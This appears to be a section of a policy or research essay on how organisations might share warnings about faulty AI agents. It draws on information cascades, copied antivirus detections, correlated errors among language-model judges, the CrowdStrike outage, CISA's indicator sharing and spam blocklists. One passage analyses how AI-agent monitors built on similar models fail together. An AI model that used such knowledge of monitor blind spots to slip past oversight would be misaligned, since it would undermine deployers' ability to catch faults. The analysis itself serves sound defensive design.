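A long line of firms does only slightly better than a single firm that trusts its own test. If each firm's test is 70 percent accurate, the line ends up wrong about 25 percent of the time and the single firm 30 percent. With 90 percent accuracy, the figures are about 6 percent and 10 percent.

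The exact figures assume even starting odds. If faults are rare, more firms must switch off before the next one ignores its own test. A firm with a lot to lose, such as the hospital in the earlier example, will follow the others sooner. But Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions a cascade will almost certainly start eventually.

Who decides first also matters. If the first firm's test is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second firm will defer to it straight away, and the whole group will be only as accurate as that test. A large AI developer or cloud company that publicly switches off an agent could easily have this effect on smaller firms. It would be better for the least expert firms to decide first, since the experts would be more willing to contradict them. Bikhchandani and colleagues doubt that this order would arise by itself.

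These cascades are also easy to break. All those decisions reflect so little evidence that one published test result can lead the next firm to use its own judgment instead of following the others, even if that result is slightly less reliable than a firm's own test.

### Counting one report twice

*Corroboration* is support for a warning from evidence that does not derive from the original report. The detector whose warnings were right 4.3 percent of the time flagged 90 faulty deployments and 1,998 sound ones. A second, independent detector of the same quality would also flag about 81 of the 90 and 40 of the 1,998. When both flag a deployment, the chance that it is faulty is 81 in 121, or about 67 percent. If a third independent detector also flagged it, the chance would rise to about 99 percent. But a copy of the first detector would flag the same deployments, so the chance would remain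 4.3 percent.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm hears of a fault from an exchange, then from its software supplier and then from a trade newsletter. If it treats these as three independent detections, it will be 99 percent sure the fault is real. But if the supplier and the newsletter were both repeating the exchange, it should be only 4.3 percent sure. Even a careful firm could make this mistake, because people who pass on a warning often leave out where they heard it.

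Antivirus companies had this problem in 2010, and the records are unusually good because of VirusTotal, a website that checks an uploaded file with dozens of companies' scanners and displays all the results. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* traces what happened to a harmless file that Panda released in March so that customers could test their connection to its servers. Panda had set its own product to flag the file. On 20 March Kaspersky, a Russian competitor, wrongly labelled it as Bredolab, which is unrelated malware. By mid-May another 22 scanning engines were flagging the file, 14 of them under the name Bredolab.

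Someone who saw only the number of scanners that flagged the harmless file would have thought the evidence overwhelming. The shared name shows that the result was copied, since 14 independent analyses would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong malware family. A warning that an AI agent deletes files contains no such distinctive mistake, so copies of it would be much harder for a recipient to recognise.

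Kaspersky had demonstrated the problem a few months earlier. Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing* explains that a German computer magazine asked the company to add a false detection for one clean file, then uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 clean files and added false detections for ten of them. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten.

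The figure of "up to 14" is for the most widely flagged file. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) objected that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one had called them merely "suspicious". ESET was a competitor of Kaspersky but had not flagged any of the files itself. Kaspersky accepted that some companies' software had probably reacted to general features of the files, without any copying. It did not report how many of the ten unlabelled files were flagged, which would have helped to distinguish copying from reactions to general features.

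The false detections may also have spread to files outside the test. According to ESET, at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings. If Kaspersky's labels had led the makers of those products to treat the compiler's output as suspicious, withdrawing the original ten labels would not have corrected the error.

Copying was tempting because companies received tens of thousands of samples a day, too many to analyse by hand. It could also protect a product's ranking. Magazines ranked products on huge collections of files that nobody had fully verified, so a company that correctly left a clean file alone could lose marks if its rivals had flagged it. A company therefore had a reason to copy a label even if it knew the label was wrong. An exchange that published which members had failed to act on a warning would create the same pressure.

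Boris Sharov, the head of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). His company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at once, and a week later half of all the products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged them. False alarms can therefore spread without anyone planting one, but someone could also plant one. Former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had tricked rivals into flagging good files, but Eugene Kaspersky, its chief executive, denied this.

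A much larger study, *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), looked for this pattern in ordinary use. The researchers had VirusTotal scan 14,423 files every day for more than a year and recorded how 65 engines labelled them. They counted one engine as influenced by another if it made the same label change within a week of the other. Many engines showed such influence, and a few tended to follow almost all the others, though no engine led all the rest.

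Zhu and colleagues also checked whether engines moved towards a label that another engine had held for at least a week. They found a weak effect, which was stronger when labels changed from harmless to malicious than the other way round. If warnings about AI behave similarly, some firms will repeat a false alarm that is left uncorrected for a week, but hardly any will be persuaded by a firm that keeps reporting that nothing is wrong. But the timing does not prove that one company copied another, because both may have reacted to the same outside blocklist at different speeds.

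### Detectors that make the same mistakes

Some of the engines agreed because they were effectively the same product. In the year of scans, Zhu and colleagues found five groups of engines, 16 engines in total, whose labels were nearly identical within each group. Some of these engines belonged to the same company, and ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine. Six engines in the largest group gave almost the same sequence of labels for 98 percent of files.

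Other engines had also learned to treat disguised code as a sign of malware. The researchers made 80 versions of two harmless programs, disguising the code with tools that legitimate companies use to protect their software. About three quarters of the engines flagged some of these files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70 percent of them. Harmless files without disguised code caused almost no false alarms. With the disguised files included, a user who wanted at least 95 percent of alarms to be correct had to require agreement from about 45 engines, and would then catch only about half of the malware.

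Many monitors of AI agents are themselves language models, which raises the question of how independent two of them are. Statisticians use a simple formula for the effective number of independent reports:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of reports and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the detectors always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number was

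9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected of nine independent judges with the same accuracy.

Buying monitors from different companies does not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers, to choose the better of two answers. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. In the same study, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as those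 of models from one company.

Adding five smaller open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. However, a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate on the main test, at 93.3 percent against 91.5 percent for the mixture. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures how much independent information the judges provide and does not predict how often their majority will be right.

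Other researchers have found similar results:

- *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. They were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new model added more than a new prompt.
- *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.
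- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82.

Some of this agreement may occur only because certain questions are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how much agreement a researcher expects from independent models, which depends in part on whether the researcher allows for question difficulty. When Kohli allowed for it, at least two thirds of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges remained. The recipient of a warning doesn't need to settle this argument, because an unusual but legitimate deployment that is hard for every monitor to judge will still set off several false alarms at once.

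None of these experiments tested monitors of AI agents, but they suggest how much a second monitor might add. Suppose it repeats half of the first one's false alarms, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5:

| Second detector | Faulty deployments that both flag | Sound deployments that both flag | Chance that a warning from both is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 40 | 67% |
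| Repeats half of the false alarms | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |
| Copy of the first | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |

Most of the second monitor's benefit is lost, even though it is as accurate as before and its verdict is independent of the first monitor's half the time on the cases that matter. To find out how much a second monitor helps, a developer should therefore measure how often it repeats the first one's false alarms, because this can't be determined from its overall accuracy.

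Individual firms have little reason to avoid the problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring system can be the best choice for each organisation and still leave them all worse off because they make the same mistakes. It is reasonable for a deployer to buy the most accurate monitor on the market, but if every deployer buys it, their matching reports provide no more evidence than a single report.

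### When shutdowns are automatic

A mistaken belief does limited damage until someone acts on it, and people can change their minds when new evidence arrives. But if software acts on warnings automatically, one false alarm can stop work at many organisations before anyone has looked at the evidence.

Take again the exchange whose 200 members each have an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any week. To be safe, they all set their agents to pause whenever two members have reported a fault in the same week. The chance of at least two false alarms is

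1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.60.

All 200 members would pause agents that were behaving properly in about three weeks out of five. If the rule required five reports, they would do so in about one week in 20. That lower rate holds only if the alarms are independent. If the members all used the same monitor, one bad update could produce five reports, or 200, in the same hour.

The closest measured example of such a failure is the outage caused by CrowdStrike, whose security software monitors customers' computers for attacks. The company regularly sends the software small data files describing new kinds of behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's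 *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the software's Windows installations were back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the file type, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied values for only 20. Earlier files accepted any value in the last field, so the mismatch did no harm. The new file required a particular value there, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read a value that did not exist. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it was built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The company had also relied on the success of earlier files of the same type.

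CrowdStrike tested new versions of its software on its own staff's machines, then released them to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The data files skipped these stages because they were meant for responding quickly to new threats. Organisations would have the same reason to skip such checks when sending warnings about AI agents.

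Unlike a false alarm, the outage came from a faulty file rather than a wrongly identified threat, so a more precise detector would not have helped. Customers all received the file from one supplier rather than copying one another, which makes the case more like a shared detector than a cascade of imitation. Recovery from a false AI alarm could also be easier. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in just over an hour, but that did not restore computers that had already crashed, whereas a deployer can usually switch a paused agent back on. The outage is therefore mainly useful for showing how fast and how far an automatic instruction can reach, and it probably overstates how long the damage from a false alarm would last.

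### Remedies and the time they take

**Recording the origin of each report** is the remedy that takes the least effort. Every warning would include a code for the original observation and a note of whether the sender saw the problem itself or is passing on someone else's report. The bookkeeping firm could then see that its three warnings came from one observation. The code need not identify the reporting firm, so it would work in schemes such as MITRE's that remove identifying details. Senders should also name the monitor and version that raised the alarm, because two firms with separate incidents may have used the same monitor. Filling in these fields takes a minute or two, but reconstructing them later is slow, and Panda could do it only because VirusTotal's results included dates and names.

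Firms need to see the evidence as well as the verdict, because knowing where a report originated is not enough to judge whether it was right. In the model of firms A to D, C's correct result would have helped D if D could have seen it, and a few more correct results would have ended the mistake. If 25 firms pooled their test results, each 70 percent accurate, and followed the majority, they would be right about 98 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they could see only each other's decisions. Only some firms need to share their results. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that with tests that are 75 percent accurate, a line of 1,000 people reaches the right decision 81 percent of the time, or 98 percent if about ten test results become public along the way.

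Full evidence can take days to share, because an agent's transcripts may contain clients' records that the sender must remove. A short summary is much faster and may be nearly as useful. "We saw two deletions in 400 runs" takes no longer to write than "this agent is faulty", and the recipient can combine it with other results. Firms should also send results that show no problem, though they might not think to. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention Lee's result that people generally converge on the right answer when they can choose from a continuous range of actions instead of only two. A firm that can choose how much to restrict its agent gives others more information than one that can only leave it on or switch it off.

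An unreliable summary can do harm if it is released very early. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that releasing weak information before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because the first few rely on it and their decisions then reveal less about what they themselves know. For this reason, they question whether health authorities should rush out uncertain findings. Once a cascade has started, however, any new public evidence helps.

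If an exchange hides other firms' verdicts until a firm has filed its own, the first firms to test an agent can't copy each other. If nine firms tested an agent separately, each with 70 percent accuracy, their majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. An exchange could ask nine members to do this and publish the results together. But everyone else would have to wait for the slowest of the nine, and a fault that appears in few runs takes a long time to test for. The exchange would need to publish whatever results it had after a deadline of perhaps a few hours.

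This method does not solve the problem of shared detectors. The nine models in Kohli's experiment judged every item without seeing each other's answers, yet their combined judgments were worth about two independent votes. The exchange would have to choose members that use different monitors, or ask some members to have people read the transcripts.

**Delaying automatic action** limits the damage when the other remedies fail. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending its data files to a small group of machines first, then to successively larger groups, waiting between groups. It also gave customers more control over when they receive the files. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the affected machines, and the company had noticed the fault before moving on, about 85,000 devices would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the last group gets its protection late. With four groups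 and two hours between them, it waits six hours, which is long enough for an attacker or a faulty agent to do a lot of harm.

Waiting is also less informative for AI warnings than it was for CrowdStrike. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but an agent paused because of a false alarm looks the same as one paused for a good reason. If an exchange pauses 1 percent of its members' agents and waits two hours, it will learn whether the pause disrupts their business, but not whether the warning was right, unless somebody tests the agent during that time. Reversible steps that cause little disruption, such as removing an agent's permission to delete files, don't need this delay.

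## What sharing cyber threat intelligence has achieved

Security teams can already send each other warnings by machine within seconds, so their field is a good test of how much speed alone helps. They exchange *threat intelligence*, which is information about attackers' methods, tools and internet addresses. Most of it consists of indicators. Government auditors have reviewed the main American system for sharing indicators five times since 2017, and researchers have measured how complete, accurate and prompt other sources are.

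### How indicators travel

Operators of critical infrastructure set up the first information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) more than two decades ago to tell each other about threats, according to *Building Collaborative Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. A bank that detects an attack can tell the financial ISAC, which warns other banks. Firms in the same sector tend to attract the same attackers, so the warnings are often relevant. For *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) interviewed the head of a threat intelligence team at an oil and gas company, who often heard of threats sooner from other firms in the sector than from paid providers.

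People who exchange warnings by email or in meetings need to know how far they may pass them on. The Traffic Light Protocol gives each message a colour:

- **Red:** only for the people who receive it directly.
- **Amber:** for the recipient's organisation and those of its clients who need to know. A stricter version excludes clients.
- **Green:** for the recipient's wider community, such as its sector, but not for the public.
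- **Clear:** for anyone.

Packt's *Threat intelligence sharing* describes the Traffic Light Protocol as a protocol for humans that is poorly suited to automated systems. It depends on trust, since a colour label does not prevent recipients from forwarding an email.

Computers need a fixed format to process threat information automatically. *STIX* (Structured Threat Information eXpression) is a language for describing threats in standard fields, and *TAXII* (Trusted Automated eXchange of Intelligence Information) is a standard for sending those descriptions between computers. A STIX record for a suspicious address might contain the address, the kind of attack, the date somebody saw it and the sender's confidence that it is malicious. A firewall that supports the format can then block the address without anyone reading the record.

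### The US government's automated system

CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing, or AIS, in March 2016. Membership is free and voluntary, and is open to federal agencies, local governments, companies, ISACs and foreign partners. An indicator passes through four steps:

1. A member's software sends CISA a STIX record.
2. CISA's software looks for personal information and refers doubtful records to a human.
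3. CISA removes the sender's name, unless the sender agrees to disclose it.
4. CISA sends the record to every member entitled to receive it.

None of these steps checks whether the indicator is right. In 2020 CISA reported receiving about 12 million indicators and sending almost the same number. That is about 33,000 a day, far too many for people to verify. WHO's outbreak team, which did verify its reports, sent out 246 in two years.

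The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, audits the system about every two years. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) contains CISA's figures for each year:

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
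| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The counts also include suggested defensive measures. Auditors could not confirm the totals for 2019 and 2020, partly because CISA staff had no direct access to the databases.

Complaints about quality began while the system was still growing. In 2017 the inspector general found that DHS had emphasised speed and volume without providing the context recipients needed. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) reported more participants and indicators but little improvement in quality. The auditors blamed staff shortages, delays in agreeing technical standards, and the small number of members that contributed anything.

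For the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), auditors interviewed eight participants, three of them federal agencies. Participants said most indicators lacked the context needed to act. A record might list an address but not why it was bad or whether attackers were still using it. Some members had also shared unconfirmed signs of malware, which set off false alerts in other members' security tools. Private companies had received false positives that were "known good indicators", such as addresses already known to be harmless. Automatically blocking these would have cut off legitimate services.

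Eight interviews are too few to establish how common such errors were, and the auditors did not measure a false positive rate. They found that context was missing because CISA had restricted some of the AIS fields for additional information and made others optional. Smaller organisations also lacked the staff to produce machine-readable records, although they could send a report by email.

### Why participation fell

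The inspector general's 2024 audit found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and the number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The annual figures suggest that members left mostly for reasons other than false alarms, despite the complaints of 2022.

One federal agency accounts for nearly all of the fall in indicators. It stopped contributing in 2022 because of unspecified security concerns about transferring data from its own system to AIS. It had been supplying about 9 million indicators, and the total fell by 9.1 million that year.

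Most of the departures came earlier. The number of participants halved in 2021, and the number of federal participants fell from 52 to 21. The auditors mainly blame CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping members that supplied data. CISA also paused its promotion of AIS in May 2022 without giving a reason, and one major organisation found out about the system only through its own research. But the pause came too late to explain the departures in 2021. Some participants complained to auditors about quality between March 2021 and January 2022, so dissatisfaction may have contributed to the losses, but this is a guess from the timing.

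The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single member, a cyber security platform that joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million instead of 10.3 million. CISA adds the collections together to get this total, so it probably counts an indicator twice if both contain it.

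A similar exchange for AI incidents could easily come to depend on one or two developers, because they hold most of the records. Its managers would learn more from counting the members that contributed something useful than from counting all the warnings.

### The allow list and the scores

CISA responded to the false positives by improving its *allow list* of items known to be harmless, which AIS should never send out as threats. An allow list works for internet addresses because a popular website's address is harmless for nearly everyone. It would be less useful for AI agents because an action such as deleting a file can be correct or disastrous depending on the deployment.

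In March 2022 CISA also introduced a new version of AIS with more fields for context and an improved confidence score. CISA can now attach its own "opinion score", based on whether its other sources corroborate the indicator. Each recipient can set its own alert threshold, as the hospital and the games studio would need to do, and ignore everything that scores below it.

Complaints continued after these changes. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, December 2025) combined reviews of seven departments and agencies for 2023 and 2024. The Department of Commerce still found that many indicators from AIS lacked enough context to show whether they were relevant. A Treasury security team had received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers were active. In May 2023 the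 Defense Intelligence Agency could not act on information from another agency because the information was inaccurate. Nobody had measured the error rate before the changes, so it is impossible to say how much they helped.

The Treasury team deals with the problem by loading indicators only from sources with a good record. When it sends out its own indicators, it includes their origin and as much context as possible. Other recipients told CISA that they had less trouble with the volume of indicators than with picking out those relevant to their sector.

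### How complete, accurate and prompt the sources are

AIS is only one source, and other sources might not share its faults. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) studied 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight of malware fingerprints. A *feed* is a regularly updated list of indicators. Some feeds were public, and others came from paid services or an exchange that Facebook ran for companies. The researchers collected them hourly from December 2017 to July 2018.

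To measure coverage, they needed an independent record of attacks. They found one for scanning, in which a computer contacts many addresses in search of weaknesses. The University of California, San Diego, monitors more than 16 million addresses that are mostly unused, so a computer that contacts many of them is probably scanning. In three months, the university recorded scans from 20.7 million addresses. Nine feeds that list scanners together contained less than 2 percent of them. Even among scanners that had probed more than 10,000 of the monitored addresses in a day, the feeds covered only about 10 percent.

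The telescope had also detected 85 percent of the scanners that the feeds listed, so most listings were correct and recipients could place some trust in them. But the feeds missed the vast majority of scanners, so recipients could conclude almost nothing from an address's absence.

No complete list of malicious addresses exists, so Li and colleagues tested accuracy by looking for obvious mistakes. They found that 33 of the 47 feeds contained at least one address that could not have been reached over the internet at the time, and 21 contained addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. One malware feed listed 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks, which serve many unrelated websites from the same machines. A company that automatically blocked everything on that feed would have lost access to many ordinary sites. These tests detect only glaring errors,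 so the real error rates are probably higher.

Most of the scanning feeds took a median of one to three days to list an address after the telescope first detected it, and the slowest took almost nine. Automatic delivery doesn't remove this delay, because most of it occurs before anyone has an indicator to send. WHO's outbreak reports had the same problem.

The feeds also overlapped surprisingly little. Among scanning addresses, 73 percent appeared on only one feed. For malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), spam and remote break-ins, the figure was over 97 percent. This limits the usefulness of CISA's corroboration scores, since most true indicators may have no second source. The antivirus companies in the previous section had the opposite problem, because copying made false detections look well supported. An exchange for AI warnings should therefore record "no one else has looked"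 separately from "others looked and found nothing".

### Whether paying for warnings helps

Even expensive sources can have limited coverage. Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading commercial providers, whose data they accessed through an internship at a customer. The providers published about 420,000 indicators between 2013 and 2018, and both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. For those groups, the average overlap between their lists was 2.8 percent for internet addresses, 4.0 percent for website names and 2.5 percent for file fingerprints.

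A rough calculation shows what such a low overlap could mean. Suppose each provider independently finds a share *q* of a group's website names. Both find *q*², and at least one finds 2*q* − *q*², so the overlap as a share of the combined list is

*q*² / (2*q* − *q*²) = *q* / (2 − *q*).

If the overlap is 4 percent, each provider finds only about 7.7 percent of the names. The true coverage may be better, because the providers watch different customers' networks and so are not equally likely to find the same names. They may also disagree about which attacks belong to which group. But if each had independently found half of the names, the overlap would have been 33 percent.

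When an indicator appeared on both lists, the second provider listed it more than a month after the first on average, though this comparison covers only 44 indicators. Less than 1 percent of the providers' indicators also appeared in four large free feeds, so customers were paying for different data. Leading providers typically charged $100,000 to $650,000 a year. AIS cost CISA about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year per participant in 2024, although some participants pass its indicators on to many other organisations.

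In interviews with 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence, Bouwman and colleagues found that customers worried less about missed threats than about their analysts' time. They liked small, selective feeds because these produced fewer false positives. This is understandable, since analysts see every false alarm but rarely learn about threats that a feed missed. For the same reason, customers' satisfaction is poor evidence of good coverage, and a satisfaction survey by an AI exchange would have the same problem.

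### A volunteer community during the pandemic

*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a large group of volunteers could do better. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition attracted more than 4,000 members and published a free blocklist of malicious website names, but it mostly collected information that the security industry already had. Names that members submitted often failed an automatic check against VirusTotal's scanners because the coalition had set a high threshold.

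The check kept false positives low, but it also favoured threats that the scanners already recognised. According to *Helping hands*, only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the names on the blocklist were related to COVID-19. Most of the rest were ordinary threats such as phishing, for which defences already existed.

The names that did concern the pandemic made up only about 1 to 3 percent of the list, but they were more valuable because a larger share of them was new. When the coalition listed them, 25.1 percent were already in existing detection systems, compared with 58.4 percent for the whole list.

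An exchange for AI incidents could make the same mistake by accepting a report only if the developer's monitor had also flagged it. It would receive few false alarms, but it would miss the failures the monitor was not built to detect, which deployers are best placed to report. It could instead have people verify the reports that the monitor had not flagged, as WHO did with press reports.

### Whether sharing has prevented attacks

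To prevent an attack, an indicator must reach an organisation that the attackers will target, and the organisation must load it into its defences in time. The attack must then match the indicator and be one that nothing else would have stopped. There is plenty of evidence for the early steps and very little for the later ones.

Even the delivery figures are less impressive when measured by what agencies received. The number of indicators shared through AIS rose almost tenfold between 2023 and 2024, and CISA made all of them available to participating federal agencies. But the number the Department of Justice received fell by a third, from 184,310 to 123,172, and the number the Department of Energy received rose by only about half, to 274,972.

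Agencies use some of the information they receive. The Treasury uses it to search its past records for traces of attackers, and the Department of Justice has used indicators from AIS to write rules for detecting intrusions. Shared information about the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a widely used software product, helped CISA and the military analyse the malware and trace its origins. DHS auditors approached 135 AIS participants for a 2025 review, and ten answered, all of them private organisations. Those ten found the system useful, but the participants who reply may well be the most satisfied.

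None of this evidence measures how many attacks sharing prevented. The inspectors general concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024 and that agencies generally received information promptly. But they defined sharing as timely if it happened in real time or as quickly as was operationally possible, so a warning could meet that standard and still arrive after the damage. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires their reviews to cover policies, security clearances, privacy, barriers and the use of information, but not whether fewer attacks succeeded.

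Some of the evidence is discouraging. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because they cost more in technology and staff "than any assumed successes warranted". Senior prosecutors generally could not recall a case that had used information shared under the law as evidence, though prosecution was never the law's main purpose. Jin, Kim and colleagues analysed about 6 million STIX records in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) and noted that few studies had examined whether such data is effective against attacks.

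The lack of evidence doesn't show that sharing fails. If a firewall blocks a connection, nobody can tell whether it would have led to a successful attack, and an organisation that avoids an attack has nothing to report. A trial could compare organisations that receive an indicator at once with others that receive it a few days later, but few members would agree to wait for a serious warning.

An exchange for AI warnings could measure its results more easily. Suppose 100 bookkeeping firms respond to a warning by removing their agents' permission to delete. If the agents then try to delete client databases at three of the firms, the logs will contain three refused commands, each of which would probably have caused a loss. The exchange could ask every recipient to report three things after a month: whether the warning applied to it, what it did, and whether the agent tried the action again.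 The answers would give the exchange an estimate of its precision as well as a count of incidents prevented, which AIS has never had.

### What an AI warning would need to contain

The commonest complaint about AIS was that recipients could not tell what an indicator meant for them. A warning about an AI agent needs even more context, since it contains no fingerprint to search for. If the bookkeeping firm wrote a usable warning about its missing database, it might include the following:

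| Information | Example | Use to the recipient | What it reveals about the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-5.6 Sol, with the date of the run | Check whether it runs the same version | Its supplier |
| Tools | File manager connected to accounting software | Rule itself out if its agent has no such tool | Its software, and possibly its trade |
| Permissions | Agent could delete client records without approval | Remove the same permission | A weakness that an intruder could exploit |
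| Trace | The instructions, then each command the agent gave | Reproduce the fault or find another cause | Clients' data and internal procedures |
| Frequency | Two deletions in 400 runs | Estimate its own risk | How heavily it uses the agent |
| Confidence | Log shows the command; developer has not confirmed the fault | Decide whether the evidence meets its own threshold | How closely it monitors the agent |
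| Origin | A code for the original observation | Avoid counting one report twice | Nothing, if the code is random |

If this warning listed the model, tools and permissions involved, a firm whose agent can only read files could quickly dismiss it. The trace and the confidence level would help other firms judge whether the agent was at fault.

An exchange should make most of these fields compulsory, since senders to AIS often left optional fields blank. It should accept "unknown" as an answer, because a firm whose agent came as part of another product may not know which model the agent uses. The exchange should also offer a short web form, because a bookkeeping firm will struggle to produce machine-readable records if federal agencies do.

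The more useful these details are, the more they reveal about the sender. In *Sharing Is Caring*, Jesus, Bains and Chang identify confidentiality as a key barrier to sharing threat intelligence. Some companies told the Department of Justice that sharing might jeopardise their operations or raise legal and competitive problems.

AIS removes the sender's name, which protects the sender fairly well when the warning is only an attacker's address. It would protect a sender much less in an AI warning. Suppose 5,000 firms run the same model, and one in ten of them has connected it to accounting software. That leaves 500. If one in 20 of those lets the agent delete records without approval, 25 remain. If the warning also names an accounting product that one in 100 of them uses, the expected number of matching firms is

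5,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 0.25.

These figures are invented and assume that the details are independent, but they show how quickly a few ordinary facts can identify a firm. Anyone who knew which firms used that product could probably name the sender. Leaving out the product's name would bring the number of possible senders back to about 25, and recipients would lose little useful information if the fault lay in the model.

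The firm could therefore send two versions. A short one, marked green, would contain the model, the type of tool, the permission, the frequency and the confidence level, enough for other deployers to decide whether to remove a permission. A full one, marked red, would include the trace and go only to named people at the developer and the exchange. The firm could replace clients' names and file contents with placeholders and still show the order of the agent's commands.

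The drawback of this arrangement is that most recipients could not check the evidence themselves. They would have to rely on the exchange's analysts or on the developer, which has an interest in blaming the firm's settings. The analysts should therefore state in the short version whether they have seen the trace and whether it supports the warning. This would add one line and give recipients more information than a score based only on how many others had reported the same thing.

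## How spam blocklists list, delist and answer for mistakes

When an exchange keeps its evidence confidential, as AI warnings will often require, recipients have to take its verdict on trust. Email operators have trusted such verdicts since 1997, when the first public *blocklist* of spam sources appeared. A blocklist is a published list of senders or addresses that recipients may choose to refuse. Lewis and Sergeant (2012) put the number of public blocklists at more than 700 in their guide to running them, *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*. Mail servers act on blocklists automatically, so a mistaken entry can cut off an innocent sender within seconds.

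### How a mail server uses a blocklist

Most blocklists use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses, because it can answer huge numbers of short questions quickly. Suppose a server at the address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message. According to ZyTrax's *DNSBL (DNS Black List)* and Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, the check goes roughly as follows:

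1. The recipient's server notes the sender's address, 192.0.2.99.
2. It reverses the four numbers and adds the blocklist's own domain name, which gives a name beginning 99.2.0.192.
3. It looks up that name in the DNS.
4. If the sender is not on the list, the reply is that no such name exists. If the sender is on it, the reply is a code, usually 127.0.0.2, which looks like an internet address but only means "listed".
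5. The server can also look up a line of text that gives the reason for the listing.

The recipient's server may then reject the message and return the reason to the sender, treat the listing as one piece of evidence among several, or ignore the listing. For example, if a spam filter gives three points for a listing and rejects any message that scores five or more, a message from a listed address will still arrive unless something else about it adds at least two points.

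### An opinion that can work like a ban

Lewis and Sergeant describe a listing as the operator's opinion. A list blocks email only when an administrator chooses to use it, so that administrator is responsible for the consequences. This is the same division of labour as in the hospital and games studio example, where the sender supplies the evidence and each recipient sets its own threshold.

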